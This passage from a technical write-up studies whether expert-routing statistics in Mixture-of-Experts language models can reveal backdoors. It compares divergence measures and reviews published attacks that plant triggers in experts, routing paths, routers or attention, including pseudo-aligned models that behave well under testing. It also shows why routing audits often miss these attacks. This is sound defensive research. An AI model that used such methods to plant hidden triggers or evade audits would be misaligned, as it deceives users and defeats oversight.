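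The divergence is infinite if the suspect uses an expert that the reference never does. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every share, but the result then depends on the constant. If the suspect gives 0.1% of its selections to such an expert, a constant of $10^{-12}$ makes this expert alone add about 0.021 nats, nearly as much as the whole divergence of suspect A. With a constant of $10^{-6}$, it adds 0.007 nats. Adding half a selection to every raw count is safer, because its effect shrinks as the sample grows.

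Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing both profiles with their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i + b_i)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, b) = \frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, m)$$

The midpoint is never zero for an expert that either model uses, so the result is always finite. It doesn't depend on which model comes first, and it can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. *RA-MoE* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new languages, still adds a constant of $10^{-12}$, which has a negligible effect in this formula.

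JS divergence is common in research on routing. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare, layer by layer, how often a model selects each expert for different languages. Herbst and colleagues use it to measure how much the tokens an expert receives differ from the layer's average. They take logarithms to base 2, which makes the maximum 1, so values in nats must be converted before they can be compared with theirs (suspect A's 0.0054 nats is 0.0078 in base 2). An expert with few tokens will show some divergence by chance, which they estimate by drawing the same number of tokens at random.

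Some researchers report the square root instead. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) notes that the square root is a true metric, so the direct distance between two profiles is never longer than a detour through a third. This is useful when an examiner is comparing several models, such as a base model, a suspect and a harmless fine-tune.

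The chi-square test divides each squared change by the expected share. If we treat the reference shares as exact and $n$ is the number of selections recorded from the suspect, the statistic is

$$X^2 = n \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(p_i - b_i)^2}{b_i}$$

For suspect B the sum is 0.019. With 100 tokens, and hence 200 selections, $X^2$ is 3.8, well below the 14.1 needed for significance at the 5% level with eight experts. With the same profiles and 10,000 tokens, it is 380. The test checks for any difference at all, so with a large enough sample it will nearly always find one between a fine-tuned model and its base.

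The resulting p-value is unreliable because the test assumes independent selections, but a token's $k$ experts must all be different, neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts, and both models read the same text. The sum without the factor $n$ is still a reasonable measure of distance. For small changes it is about twice the KL divergence. This approximation is accurate for suspect B (0.0190 against a KL divergence of 0.0095) but poor for suspect A (0.0945 against 0.0278), because a fourfold increase is too large a change.

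### Why the measures disagree

Applied to the invented example, the measures split into two groups.

| Measure | Suspect A | Suspect B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.994 | 0.990 | B |
| Pearson correlation | 0.985 | 0.937 | B |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.976 | 0.929 | B |
| Total variation | 0.030 | 0.065 | B |
| KL, suspect from reference (nats) | 0.028 | 0.0095 | A |
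| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.0054 | 0.0024 | A |
| Chi-square sum, without $n$ | 0.0945 | 0.0190 | A |

Experts 1 and 8 in suspect A show where the reversal comes from. Both shares changed by 0.03, so they add equally to the total variation. The chi-square sum divides the squared change by the original share, which gives 0.0009 / 0.20 = 0.0045 for expert 1 and 0.0009 / 0.01 = 0.09 for expert 8, twenty times as much. KL and JS divergence behave similarly because they depend on ratios, and expert 8 accounts for 89% of suspect A's JS divergence. In suspect B, no expert's share changed by more than about a sixth of its original value, so all the ratios are close to 1 and the divergences stay small.

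Neither group of measures is correct in general. A divergence is the better choice if an examiner suspects that someone has trained a rarely used expert to do more, but it is also the most exposed to chance, because the frequencies of rare experts are the hardest to estimate precisely. Total variation is steadier and easier to interpret, but a large shift among frequently used experts can hide a small one elsewhere. It seems best to report one measure from each group and list the experts that contribute most to each. The examiner should choose the measures before looking at the suspect model, since trying seven and keeping the most alarming result would raise the rate of false alarms.

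### Equal frequencies, different routing

All the measures so far use totals, which can match even when the routing of individual tokens differs completely. For example, two models might each have a layer with four experts and $k = 2$, and receive the same set of prompts, with half the tokens from code and half from prose. Model X sends every code token to experts 1 and 2 and every prose token to experts 3 and 4. Model Y does the opposite. Every expert in both models has a frequency of 0.5, so every distance between the profiles is zero, although no token goes to the same experts in the two models.

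Token-by-token overlap detects this. With $\mathcal{K}_t$ as the set of experts selected for token $t$, it is

$$O = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\left|\mathcal{K}_t^{\text{sus}} \cap \mathcal{K}_t^{\text{ref}}\right|}{k}$$

Models X and Y have an overlap of 0, and a model compared with itself has an overlap of 1. Each replaced expert moves one selection, so the total variation between the two models' totals can't exceed $1 - O$. Suspect B's total variation of 0.065 therefore implies an overlap of at most 0.935. A small total variation doesn't guarantee a high overlap, as X and Y show.

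Muennighoff and colleagues use this overlap to track OLMoE during pretraining, comparing earlier checkpoints with the final one. They note that random selection would give 12.5%, since the model picks 8 of 64 experts. The same calculation gives 25% for Mixtral. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which describes a set of openly documented research models, calculates the overlap for the top 1, 2, 4 and 8 experts. In most layers the overlap passed 70% by the midpoint of training. It was higher when the comparison covered fewer experts, which suggests that the router's top choices are more stable than its lower-ranked ones.

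Some papers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts across both sets. If one of eight experts changes, the overlap is 7/8 = 0.875 but the Jaccard index is 7/9 = 0.778, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. Other papers use the word "overlap" differently. *RARE* (2026) adds up the routing weights over all tokens, then counts the top experts that two inputs share. A version of this based on selection counts would show no change in either suspect in the example, because experts 1 and 2 remain the top two in both.

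Overlap counts a trivial swap between experts the same as an important one. Sakthivel and colleagues found that sending a token to its ninth-best expert instead of its eighth-best did very little harm to OLMoE's predictions. Their compressed models with more such swaps did predict worse, with a correlation of 0.91 across 16 configurations, but they attribute the damage to the errors in the weights that accompanied the swaps. A low overlap may therefore result largely from near ties that went the other way. A simple check is to repeat the calculation for the top one or two experts, as *FLAME-MoE* does.

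An examiner who has only totals can recover some of the lost detail by keeping separate counts for each kind of text. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) defines a statistic for this, the average distance between each group's routing and the overall routing:

$$S = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|P_{g,i} - \bar{P}_i\right|$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $P_{g,i}$ is expert $i$'s share in group $g$, and $\bar{P}_i$ is the average of that share over the groups. The statistic is 0 if the model routes every group alike. Models X and Y both score 1 because they separate code from prose equally sharply. The statistic therefore distinguishes a model that specialises from one that doesn't, but to tell X from Y the examiner has to compare X's code profile with Y's and X's prose profile with Y's.

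### Combining the layers

Each measure gives one value per layer, but an audit usually needs one value per model. The most common solution is to take the plain average across layers, as *Router Drift Control*, *RARE* and Kim and colleagues all do. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* explains that averaging stops a single layer from dominating the comparison. This helps when classifying prompts but may make a backdoor harder to find, because Wang and colleagues modify two experts in a single layer.

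Suppose fine-tuning gives 31 of Mixtral's 32 layers a JS divergence of 0.0010, and the remaining layer has changed as in suspect A, with a divergence of 0.0054. The average over layers is 0.00114. A harmless model with a divergence of 0.0012 in every layer would have a higher average and look more suspicious. The maximum over layers is 0.0054 for the first model and 0.0012 for the second.

The maximum has drawbacks too. The largest of 32 noisy values is high even if nothing is wrong, so the examiner has to compare it with the maxima of other models, not with typical layers. The maximum also tends to come from whichever layers normally change most. When Wang, Li and Li fine-tuned the attention weights of Mixtral, routing changed mostly in the first four and last eight layers. When they trained only the experts, the changes were smaller and more even. *SAME* (2026) studied models that learn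 a series of tasks involving images and text, and instead found weak drift in early layers and stronger drift in deep ones. Wang and colleagues usually attacked layer 12 of Mixtral, near the middle, where a modest anomaly could easily be smaller than the ordinary change at either end.

One way around this is to rescale each layer's divergence before combining the layers. *RA-MoE* divides a layer's JS divergence by the gap between the highest possible entropy and the average entropy of the two profiles. Entropy measures how evenly usage is spread, so the gap is small in layers that use all their experts about equally. These layers have little room to diverge, and dividing by a small gap gives their changes more weight but also magnifies their noise. For an audit, a more direct approach is to divide each layer's change by the change that harmless fine-tuning typically causes in the same layer,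 provided the examiner has harmlessly fine-tuned models to measure.

Wang, Li and Li join the frequencies from all the layers into one list and calculate a single similarity instead of scoring each layer separately. With cosine similarity, this gives more influence to layers with uneven usage because their squared frequencies have a larger sum. Whatever the method, the examiner should keep the individual layer values, since 32 numbers are few enough to read through and see whether a high score comes from one layer or all of them.

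### Routing signatures that reveal distillation

The most developed use of such comparisons to investigate a model's history is detecting distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Companies sometimes forbid this. *Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) argues that a student learns the teacher's routing patterns along with its answers.

The method records two signatures in the last MoE layer, specialisation and collaboration. Specialisation is each expert's share of selections in each subject area, and collaboration is how often each pair of experts works on the same input. The method compares the teacher's signatures with the student's using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least total distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into another. The two models have no common numbering of experts, so the method takes the smallest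 distance over all possible renumberings.

An audit against a base model shouldn't copy that last step, because fine-tuning normally preserves the experts' numbering and allowing renumbering discards information. In the invented example, matching the experts freely would reduce suspect B's total variation from 0.065 to 0.015, because most of its drift consists of experts changing places. Suspect A would stay at 0.030, so it would now have the larger total variation.

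Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, but worked only with its text. They obtained routing data from a stand-in, the MoE model Moonlight-16B-A3B, which they trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers to 280 prompts. The students were OLMoE models trained on nine datasets of code, mathematics, science and riddles, once with distillation and once without. For each pair, the researchers averaged the two distances and classified the model closer to the teacher as distilled.

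The routing comparison was right for 8 of the 9 pairs. The reported accuracy of 94% is an average over four subject areas, with 100% on three and 75% on code. The strongest competing method, which used only the models' text, averaged 88% and was right for 7 pairs, so routing got only one more pair right. The choice of layer made more difference, with average accuracy rising from 46% with the first MoE layer to 85% with the middle one and 94% with the last.

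In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained stand-ins for the students as well, and identified all nine pairs correctly. They suggest that using the same architecture on both sides made the comparison cleaner. But all the routing came from the stand-ins, which had learned from text from the models they stood in for, so the experiment didn't test what an examiner could learn from a suspect's own routers.

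The 8 correct pairs show that training data can leave a detectable trace in a model's routing. That is encouraging for reconstructing how a model was trained, but it doesn't carry over easily to backdoors. The method always chose between two models, exactly one of which was distilled. In the first experiment, the distilled model's specialisation distance was only 4% to 20% lower than its partner's in the pairs the method got right. That difference is enough to rank two models trained on the same dataset, but might not be visible if the datasets differed. An examiner with one downloaded checkpoint has no second model to compare it with and needs a cut-off value instead.

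The training also differed, because a distilled student learns from the teacher's text throughout, whereas Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples in their attack. Neither student in a pair was malicious, so the method was detecting the effects of ordinary training. If routing is that sensitive to harmless data, a harmless fine-tune will also make a model's routing differ from that of its base.

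*RouteMark* (2025) applies a similar idea to stolen components. In models made by merging several fine-tuned ones, it fingerprints each expert with a table of the scores that the routers give it for each task in each layer. Experts that someone has added or replaced don't match the original fingerprints. Comparing experts one at a time would suit an audit for changes confined to one or two of them. However, a mismatch would show only that the routers score an expert differently, which could be because an honest owner retrained it.

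## What backdoors change in the routing

A backdoor has to make a model's output depend on the trigger, but it doesn't have to change which experts run. An attacker can store the malicious behaviour in the experts, the routers, the attention modules, or several of these, and each choice affects the routing log differently. The log also depends on whether the prompts contain the trigger. Triggered prompts would be the most useful to an examiner, but an examiner normally has only clean ones.

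A layer's log can change for two reasons. If $w_i$ is the list of router weights for expert $i$ and $q$ is the hidden state that reaches the router, the expert's score is $w_i \cdot q$. If tampering changes the weights by $\Delta w_i$ and the hidden state by $\Delta q$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_i = w_i \cdot \Delta q + \Delta w_i \cdot (q + \Delta q)$$

The first term comes from changes earlier in the model, and the second from changes to the router itself. These changes affect which experts are selected only if the new scores move an expert into or out of the top $k$. *RASET* (2026) reports that safety behaviour in general can change without a large shift in the experts a model selects.

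### Backdoors in selected experts

In the best-documented attack, Wang and colleagues trained two experts in one layer, both rarely used on the target task, along with the model's attention modules. They left the weights of the routers and all other experts unchanged, so $\Delta w_i$ is zero everywhere.

They also worked out how much the modified experts can affect their layer directly. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of modified experts and $\Delta_i(q)$ the change in expert $i$'s output. For given router choices and a given hidden state, the layer's output changes by

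$$\Delta h(q) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{I}_k(q)} \alpha_i(q)\, \Delta_i(q)$$

If the router selects neither modified expert for a token, the new expert weights have no direct effect on that token. Otherwise, the effect is at most the modified experts' combined gate weight times the larger of their output changes. The backdoor therefore needs the trigger to route tokens to the modified experts, and clean text should use them as little as possible.

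In OLMoE, at least 97.8% of tokens in clean prompts bypassed both modified experts. In Mixtral, even a little-used expert processes many tokens because each layer has only eight experts, and the modified experts could have directly affected up to 42% of tokens.

The formula leaves out the attention modules, and Wang and colleagues note that training these can also change hidden states and routing decisions. These changes also occur on clean prompts and outside the attacked layer. Much of the routing drift on clean text may therefore come from attention training, which a harmless fine-tune of the same parts would also include. That would help explain why routing failed to separate the backdoored model from the harmless fine-tune in their audit.

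An attack that changes only experts would leave a more distinctive pattern. For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted an older method that edits every routed expert in one layer and nothing else. The edited layer and all earlier layers must then select the same experts as the reference model on the same text, apart from rounding differences, because nothing before their routers has changed. Only later layers can differ. This pattern would show an examiner roughly where the edit was, but comparing the two models' weights would show it more directly. The pattern also wouldn't prove an attack, since an honest owner could have edited one layer.

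A backdoor can be inactive even when the model uses the modified experts. When Wang and colleagues forced clean inputs through these experts at as many token positions as a trigger would occupy, none of 200 inputs produced the attacker's output in any of the three models. Restoring the experts' original weights does stop the attack, so the attack still depends on the modified experts.

A second experiment supports this. It used a model backdoored by modifying the two OLMoE experts described earlier, which process few tokens on general instructions but more than half on chat conversations. The model's summaries of these conversations scored as well as those of a model trained without poisoned data, and the attack still succeeded on 499 of 500 triggered instructions. Experts that carry a backdoor can therefore be among the most used in their layer on harmless text.

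Backdoors can also work through frequently used experts. On AGNews, Wang and colleagues modified these experts and got attack success rates of 100% in Mixtral and 97.2% in OLMoE. Rare experts had a clearer advantage when the goal was to make the model insult its users. In Mixtral, those attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time with rare experts and 84.5% with frequently used ones. An audit that looked only at rare experts would therefore miss some workable backdoors.

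An attacker doesn't need to choose the trigger for its effect on routing either. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed phrase as the trigger and trained all the experts, the insult attack succeeded 98% of the time in Mixtral and 100% in OLMoE. They didn't report expert usage for these models, but their design doesn't require a distinctive routing pattern.

### How the trigger changes expert usage

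Wang and colleagues also measured the size (root mean square) of each modified expert's output on the tokens routed to it, using the 500 prompts they ran with and without the trigger. The last column shows how often an average routed expert is selected.

| Model and modified expert | Activation frequency, without → with trigger | Output size when selected, without → with trigger | Average expert's frequency |
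|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, expert 5 | 19.58% → 22.82% | 0.660 → 1.312 | 25% |
| Mixtral, expert 7 | 22.35% → 21.03% | 0.597 → 0.592 | 25% |
| OLMoE, expert 7 | 1.87% → 7.80% | 0.122 → 0.599 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE, expert 14 | 0.30% → 1.14% | 0.178 → 0.149 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, expert 22 | 2.83% → 3.15% | 0.999 → 1.105 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, expert 45 | 2.98% → 7.56% | 0.295 → 4.566 | 9.4% |

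The trigger had a large effect on one expert in OLMoE and on expert 45 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, but both were still selected less often than the average expert in their layer. In Mixtral, one modified expert gained tokens and the other lost some, so their combined selection frequency rose by less than 2 percentage points. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, expert 45 ran about 2.5 times as often and its output was more than 15 times as large when it ran, but a log of selections would show only the increase in frequency.

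The size of these rises depends on prompt length. The trigger was two tokens long. If both went to OLMoE's expert 7 and no other selection changed, an average prompt length of about 31 tokens would produce the whole rise from 1.87% to 7.80%. In a 500-token prompt, the same two selections would add only 0.4 percentage points. Attention could also change the routing of tokens after the trigger, so the two trigger tokens may not account for the entire rise.

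Wang and colleagues then tested whether a user could spot the modified experts from their overall usage. They took 800 film-review sentences from SST-2, the dataset for their sentiment task, and put the trigger in every one. The modified experts stayed below the median usage for their layer, even though this test was far more favourable to the user than any realistic setting.

This test shows that looking for unusually busy experts within one model doesn't help. It is less informative about comparisons with a reference model, because an expert's usage can quadruple and still be below the median. But such comparisons also have a problem, because the original model already routed the trigger to the chosen experts. Before the malicious training, at least one trigger token went to at least one of these experts in all 600 AGNews inputs tested on Mixtral and OLMoE, and in 593 of 600 on DeepSeek-MoE-16B.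 After training, this happened in all 600 inputs on all three models.

Even an examiner who had the trigger might find similar expert selections in both models, because the training mainly changed what happens after routing. The test counts an input as a success if a single trigger token reaches a single chosen expert, so it could miss a change in how many tokens go there. Still, its result makes it likely that the reference model would show much of the same rise in expert usage on the same triggered prompts.

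### Backdoors in routing paths

Zhao and colleagues control the routing much more tightly. Their attack, BadSwitch, selects a group of experts in every layer, choosing those whose training signals differ most between triggered and clean examples. For a triggered input, each router may choose only from this group. Clean inputs can still use every expert:

$$\text{selected experts} = \begin{cases} \text{top } k \text{ within the group}, & \text{if the input is triggered} \\ \text{top } k \text{ among all experts}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

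They tested three models. In Switch Transformer, an older Google model that selects one of 8 experts in each layer, the group had 3 experts. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, it had 12 of the 60 routed experts, and in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, it had 18 of 64.

If a deployed DeepSeek-MoE-16B model enforced this rule, 46 of the 64 routed experts in each layer would never run on a triggered prompt. The other 18 would each process a third of the tokens on average, compared with 9.4% for an average expert on ordinary text. A single prompt of moderate length would probably be enough to reveal this pattern. Clean prompts would show only the routing drift from training, in which half of the examples were poisoned.

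Zhao and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 100%, which they reached in DeepSeek-MoE-16B on both film reviews and news topics. However, the rule requires the software running the model to detect whether each input contains the trigger, and someone who only publishes a checkpoint doesn't control the software other people run it with.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested an adapted version without any outside control of the routing. Its success rate ranged from 0.0% to 15.7% across three models and six tasks. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the one model that both groups attacked, it was 9.3% on film reviews and 1.1% on news. Their explanation is that the model's own routers don't reliably select the experts that learned the malicious behaviour. The comparison isn't exact, since Wang and colleagues had to adapt the method to their setting and used a different target topic for news, but these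 differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One result from Zhao and colleagues complicates this explanation. When they enlarged the group in Switch Transformer to all eight experts, which amounts to ordinary routing, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 90% for a group of three. (The success rate also varied between 70% and 90% over ten rounds of training, so a three-point difference means little.) But when they restricted triggered inputs to randomly chosen groups, the success rate fell to 42–53%. A possible explanation for both results is that a model trained with ordinary routing can learn an ordinary backdoor, while one trained with restricted routing may come to depend on the restriction.

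An examiner mainly needs to know who runs the model. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a review-writing assistant and secretly sells favourable reviews. Such a company could enforce the routing rule, but it would also control the software that produces the logs. Someone who downloads only the weights and runs them in standard software won't enforce the rule. The strong trace then disappears, and evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that most of the attack does too. If a model comes with its own code for running it, the examiner should check that code for a routing rule before analysing any counts.

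### Backdoors in the router alone

An attacker can also leave every expert unchanged and train only the routers. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (ICML 2026) reports such an experiment on OLMoE. Pseudo-aligned models behave well under testing but pursue a different objective on other inputs. After fine-tuning on contaminated data, the model produced the target behaviour on triggered inputs and kept its accuracy on clean ones. The experts could already do all the computation needed for the target behaviour, and the routers only had to combine it differently.

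To find out which experts mattered, the researchers identified the expert in each layer that the model used more often when the trigger was present, and prevented the model from using it. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, this masking reduced the rate of target behaviour on triggered inputs from about 99.8% to about 23%. Masking comparable experts that had no special link to the trigger had little effect. The remaining 23% could come from other experts, or from inputs for which the model would have given the target answer anyway.

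Masking one layer at a time and intervening on the experts' outputs traced most of the effect to a single expert in layer 2. This is good evidence that a backdoor can operate through a specific routing choice. However, an examiner who doesn't know the trigger couldn't repeat this search. Masking each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts in turn wouldn't help either, because without the trigger there would be no malicious output to suppress.

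In a model without the contamination, the same expert was already associated with the trigger but didn't control the output. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the trigger led to the chosen experts before any malicious training. The two attacks modify different parts of the model, but both backdoors used a route that already existed in the harmless model. If that is common, which experts a trigger selects is weak evidence of tampering, even for someone who has the trigger.

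Training the router can give an expert more control over the output even if the router was already selecting that expert. The training may raise the expert's gate weight, or it may change which experts are selected alongside it or in later layers. A log of selections would not show a change in gate weight, so gate weights are worth recording if an examiner suspects the routers.

Clean prompts might be more informative here than for the other kinds of backdoor. The training changes $w_i$ directly, so it can alter the scores of every token, including tokens unrelated to the trigger. In OLMoE, the gap between the last selected expert and the next one is often narrow, so a small change in score could change which experts are selected for many tokens without affecting accuracy. This is only a prediction from the arithmetic, and it would also apply to any benign fine-tune that trains the routers.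 An attacker's training might also leave clean scores almost unchanged. A simpler check is to compare the router weights with those of the reference. If they are identical, the backdoor can't be in the routers alone.

### Backdoors in attention alone

If an attacker trains only the attention modules, the experts and routers keep their original weights, so the change in scores reduces to $w_i \cdot \Delta q$. Attention comes before the experts in each layer, so even the first router can receive a different hidden state.

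The change in the hidden state doesn't have to change which experts the router selects. Attention could carry information about the trigger to the end of the prompt while every token keeps its usual experts. Or the router could select many experts slightly more or less often, with no single difference large enough to stand out. On clean prompts, the log would show whatever routing drift the attention training caused. That drift can be considerable, since Wang, Li and Li found clear routing changes in Mixtral after training its attention weights for harmless tasks.

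There is little direct evidence for this case. Wang and colleagues confirm that attention training can affect routing indirectly, but they measured routing in backdoored models whose experts had also been modified, so the contribution of attention can't be isolated. Realistic test models do exist, including the backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a very large MoE model, described in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*.

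Attention modules may be a better place to look for backdoors than routing counts. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned language models show distinctive patterns in their attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, when a trigger is present. Their scanner uses these patterns, together with the models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples, to recover possible triggers without knowing the real one. Routing counts include neither the attention patterns nor the memorised examples.

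### How ordinary prompts dilute the trace

The measurements on triggered prompts represent the best case for detection, because every prompt contained the trigger. In logs from a model in service, perhaps one prompt in a hundred would. If a fraction $\pi$ of prompts contains the trigger and all prompts are about equally long, an expert's overall frequency is

$$p_1 = (1-\pi)\,p_0 + \pi\, p_{\text{trig}}$$

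where $p_0$ is its frequency on clean prompts and $p_{\text{trig}}$ its frequency on triggered ones. For expert 7 in OLMoE, with 1% of prompts triggered, this gives 0.99 × 1.87% + 0.01 × 7.80% = 1.93%. The rise is 0.06 percentage points.

Sampling error can easily hide such a small difference. Suppose an examiner estimates $p_1$ from $T$ tokens in the suspect model and $p_0$ from $T$ tokens in the reference model, and that the tokens are independent. The standard error of the difference is

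$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{T}}$$

The difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, when

$$T = \frac{1.96^2\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For the OLMoE expert, this is roughly 400,000 tokens per model. The same calculation for the most affected expert in each of the three models gives the following figures.

| Model and expert | Rise if every prompt is triggered | Rise if 1% are triggered | Tokens needed per model at 1% |
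|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, expert 7 | 5.93 points | 0.059 points | 0.4 million |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, expert 45 | 4.58 points | 0.046 points | 1.1 million |
| Mixtral, expert 5 | 3.24 points | 0.032 points | 11.5 million |

Mixtral needs far more tokens because its expert's usage rises less and its higher baseline usage makes the sampling error larger. For small $\pi$, the number of tokens needed grows as $1/\pi^2$. For the OLMoE expert, about 4,600 tokens per model would be enough if 10% of prompts contained the trigger, but about 40 million would be needed if only 0.1% did.

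These figures are optimistic. At 400,000 tokens the expected difference is exactly at the threshold, so the measured difference would fall below it about half the time by chance. Detecting the rise in 80% of attempts would take about 830,000 tokens. The examiner also doesn't know which expert to test, and at the 5% level about 51 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts would exceed the threshold by chance. With a stricter threshold that allowed for 1,024 tests, it would take about 1.7 million tokens for the expected difference to reach the threshold.

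Real tokens aren't independent either. For the expert in the earlier example whose use was concentrated in four prompts, the standard error was seven times the binomial estimate. An error that large would require 49 times as many tokens, or about 20 million.

Running both models on the same prompts would remove much of this noise, but it could also remove the signal. The calculation assumes that the reference model uses the expert at its clean rate of 1.87%. If the reference model's router also sends the trigger tokens to that expert, as the tests before and after training suggest, usage rises in both models and most of the difference disappears. Comparing the suspect model's recent traffic with separate clean prompts would avoid this problem, but then a change in subject or format could easily shift the expert's usage by more than 0.06 points.

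If no prompt contains the trigger, as is normal in a checkpoint audit, $\pi$ is zero and $p_1$ equals $p_0$, so this signal is absent no matter how many tokens the examiner collects. Any difference in routing must then come from how the attacker's training affects routing on clean text. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, 99% of the training examples were clean.

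## How ordinary fine-tuning changes the routing

Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's routing without poisoned data. Developers may retrain the router, or retrain other parts of the model, which changes the hidden states the router receives. They may also change how training balances the load between experts, teach the model a new subject or format, or use reinforcement learning. All of these cause routing drift, and some produce the same patterns as a backdoor.

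### How a small shift swaps two experts

Suppose a layer has three experts and $k = 2$, and a token's hidden state is $q = (1, 0.5)$. Each expert's score is again $w_i \cdot q$. The last column gives the scores if the hidden state is $(0.98, 0.54)$ instead.

| Expert | Router weights | Score at (1, 0.5) | Score at (0.98, 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.64) | 1.52 | 1.522 |
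| 3 | (0.8, 1.38) | 1.49 | 1.529 |

The router initially selects experts 1 and 2. If fine-tuning an earlier layer shifts the hidden state by $\Delta q = (-0.02, 0.04)$, expert 3 overtakes expert 2 and replaces it, although nobody has changed the router or the experts. The swap happens whenever the shift closes the gap of 0.03 between the two scores:

$$(w_3 - w_2) \cdot \Delta q > 0.03$$

Here the left side is $(-0.4)(-0.02) + (0.74)(0.04) = 0.0376$. The shift turns the hidden state by only 2.3 degrees.

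Half of the token's selected experts have changed, so its overlap with the original selection is 0.5. But the router's probabilities have hardly moved. Expert 3's rises from 27.1% to 27.8%, and the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is 0.00015 nats. A study that measures drift with router probabilities can therefore report almost no drift even when many selections change.

Real models have many near ties like this one. A single swap has no visible effect on a routing profile, and swaps in opposite directions cancel out. But swaps add up if fine-tuning shifts many hidden states in a similar direction, so that the near ties resolve in favor of the same experts. An expert that runs on 1% of tokens and narrowly misses selection on another 3% could then run four times as often without any change to its weights.

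### Retrained routers

When developers fine-tune all of a model's weights, they normally train the routers too. Suppose the model would predict better with less of expert 2's output on the token above. Plain gradient descent lowers the expert's score by subtracting a multiple of the hidden state $q$ from its router weights. Subtracting $0.032q$ lowers the score by $0.032\,(q \cdot q) = 0.04$, from 1.52 to 1.48, and expert 3 replaces expert 2.

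The same update affects other tokens. For a token with hidden state $q'$, expert 2's score changes by

$$\Delta s_2 = -0.032\,(q \cdot q')$$

The score falls by about the same amount if $q'$ is close to $q$, and doesn't change if the two are at right angles. Real training uses more elaborate updates over many tokens, but the basic pattern should hold, so a retrained router's scores should change most on text that resembles the training data.

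He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, measured how far fine-tuning moves router probabilities from those of the base model. They compared standard fine-tuning, which passes the router a training signal only through the selected experts; DenseMixer, an existing method that passes one through all experts; and their own method, ExpertCondenser. Standard fine-tuning and DenseMixer both produced a large KL divergence from the base model, while ExpertCondenser produced very little. The graph of these results has no numerical values, so it shows that ordinary training can change the router considerably, but not by how much. The fine-tuning data were harmless, mainly mathematics problems and common-sense questions.

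ExpertCondenser keeps the router's probabilities nearly unchanged but greatly changes which experts run. In each layer, it designates two "condenser" experts that process every token, although their gate weights still vary from token to token. Qwen1.5-MoE selects 4 of 60 routed experts per token, so an average expert processes 6.7% of tokens. The condenser experts take two of those four selections, leaving two for the other 58 experts, which then process an average of 3.4% of tokens each. If the two condenser experts had average usage beforehand, the total variation distance from the base model would be at least 0.47. This figure is calculated from the design, not measured, but He, Ding and colleagues show that the condenser experts dominate the activation counts in every layer.

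Comparing router probabilities would therefore show little drift in such a model, even though counting selections would show an extreme change. The software that runs the model must also force the selection of the condenser experts. When the researchers let these experts compete for selection like any others, accuracy on mathematics problems fell in both models they tested. Code that overrides a model's router therefore doesn't prove an attack, since it could be part of a legitimate training method.

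ExpertCondenser also changed the outputs of the MoE layers more than the other methods did. This suggests that measuring expert outputs instead of selections wouldn't solve the false-alarm problem, because harmless training can change outputs substantially even when router probabilities barely change. This is an inference, since the researchers studied accuracy and did not run a backdoor detector on their models.

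### Frozen routers with altered inputs

Many developers don't train the router. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to chosen parts of the model. For OLMoE, Kim and colleagues list LoRA settings that train about 1 million parameters, or 0.015% of the model, all in the attention modules. These settings leave the router's weights unchanged but change its inputs, as in the example with three experts.

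Kim and colleagues mainly studied safety. A chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests may depend on particular experts to do so, and they wanted to know whether fine-tuning routes harmful requests away from those experts. They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on each of two datasets. The first contained 5,500 general instruction examples from Alpaca, and the second combined 5,000 conversation summarisation examples from SAMSum with 500 harmful examples. During training, they measured the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned router probabilities on harmful instructions.

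In all three models, routing on harmful instructions drifted further from the original as training on the harmless Alpaca data continued, and the models gave more unsafe answers. Training on the mixture with harmful examples caused more drift and a much larger rise in unsafe answers. The paper shows the amounts in graphs. The listed LoRA settings probably also apply to this experiment, in which case the drift came entirely from changes in the hidden states.

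It isn't clear how much of the extra drift came from the harmful examples, because the two training sets also differ in their ordinary content. One contains general instructions, and the other contains mostly conversations to summarise. A third model, trained on the 5,000 conversations without the harmful examples, would have separated the two effects. An examiner has the same difficulty when comparing a suspect model with a harmless model trained for a different task.

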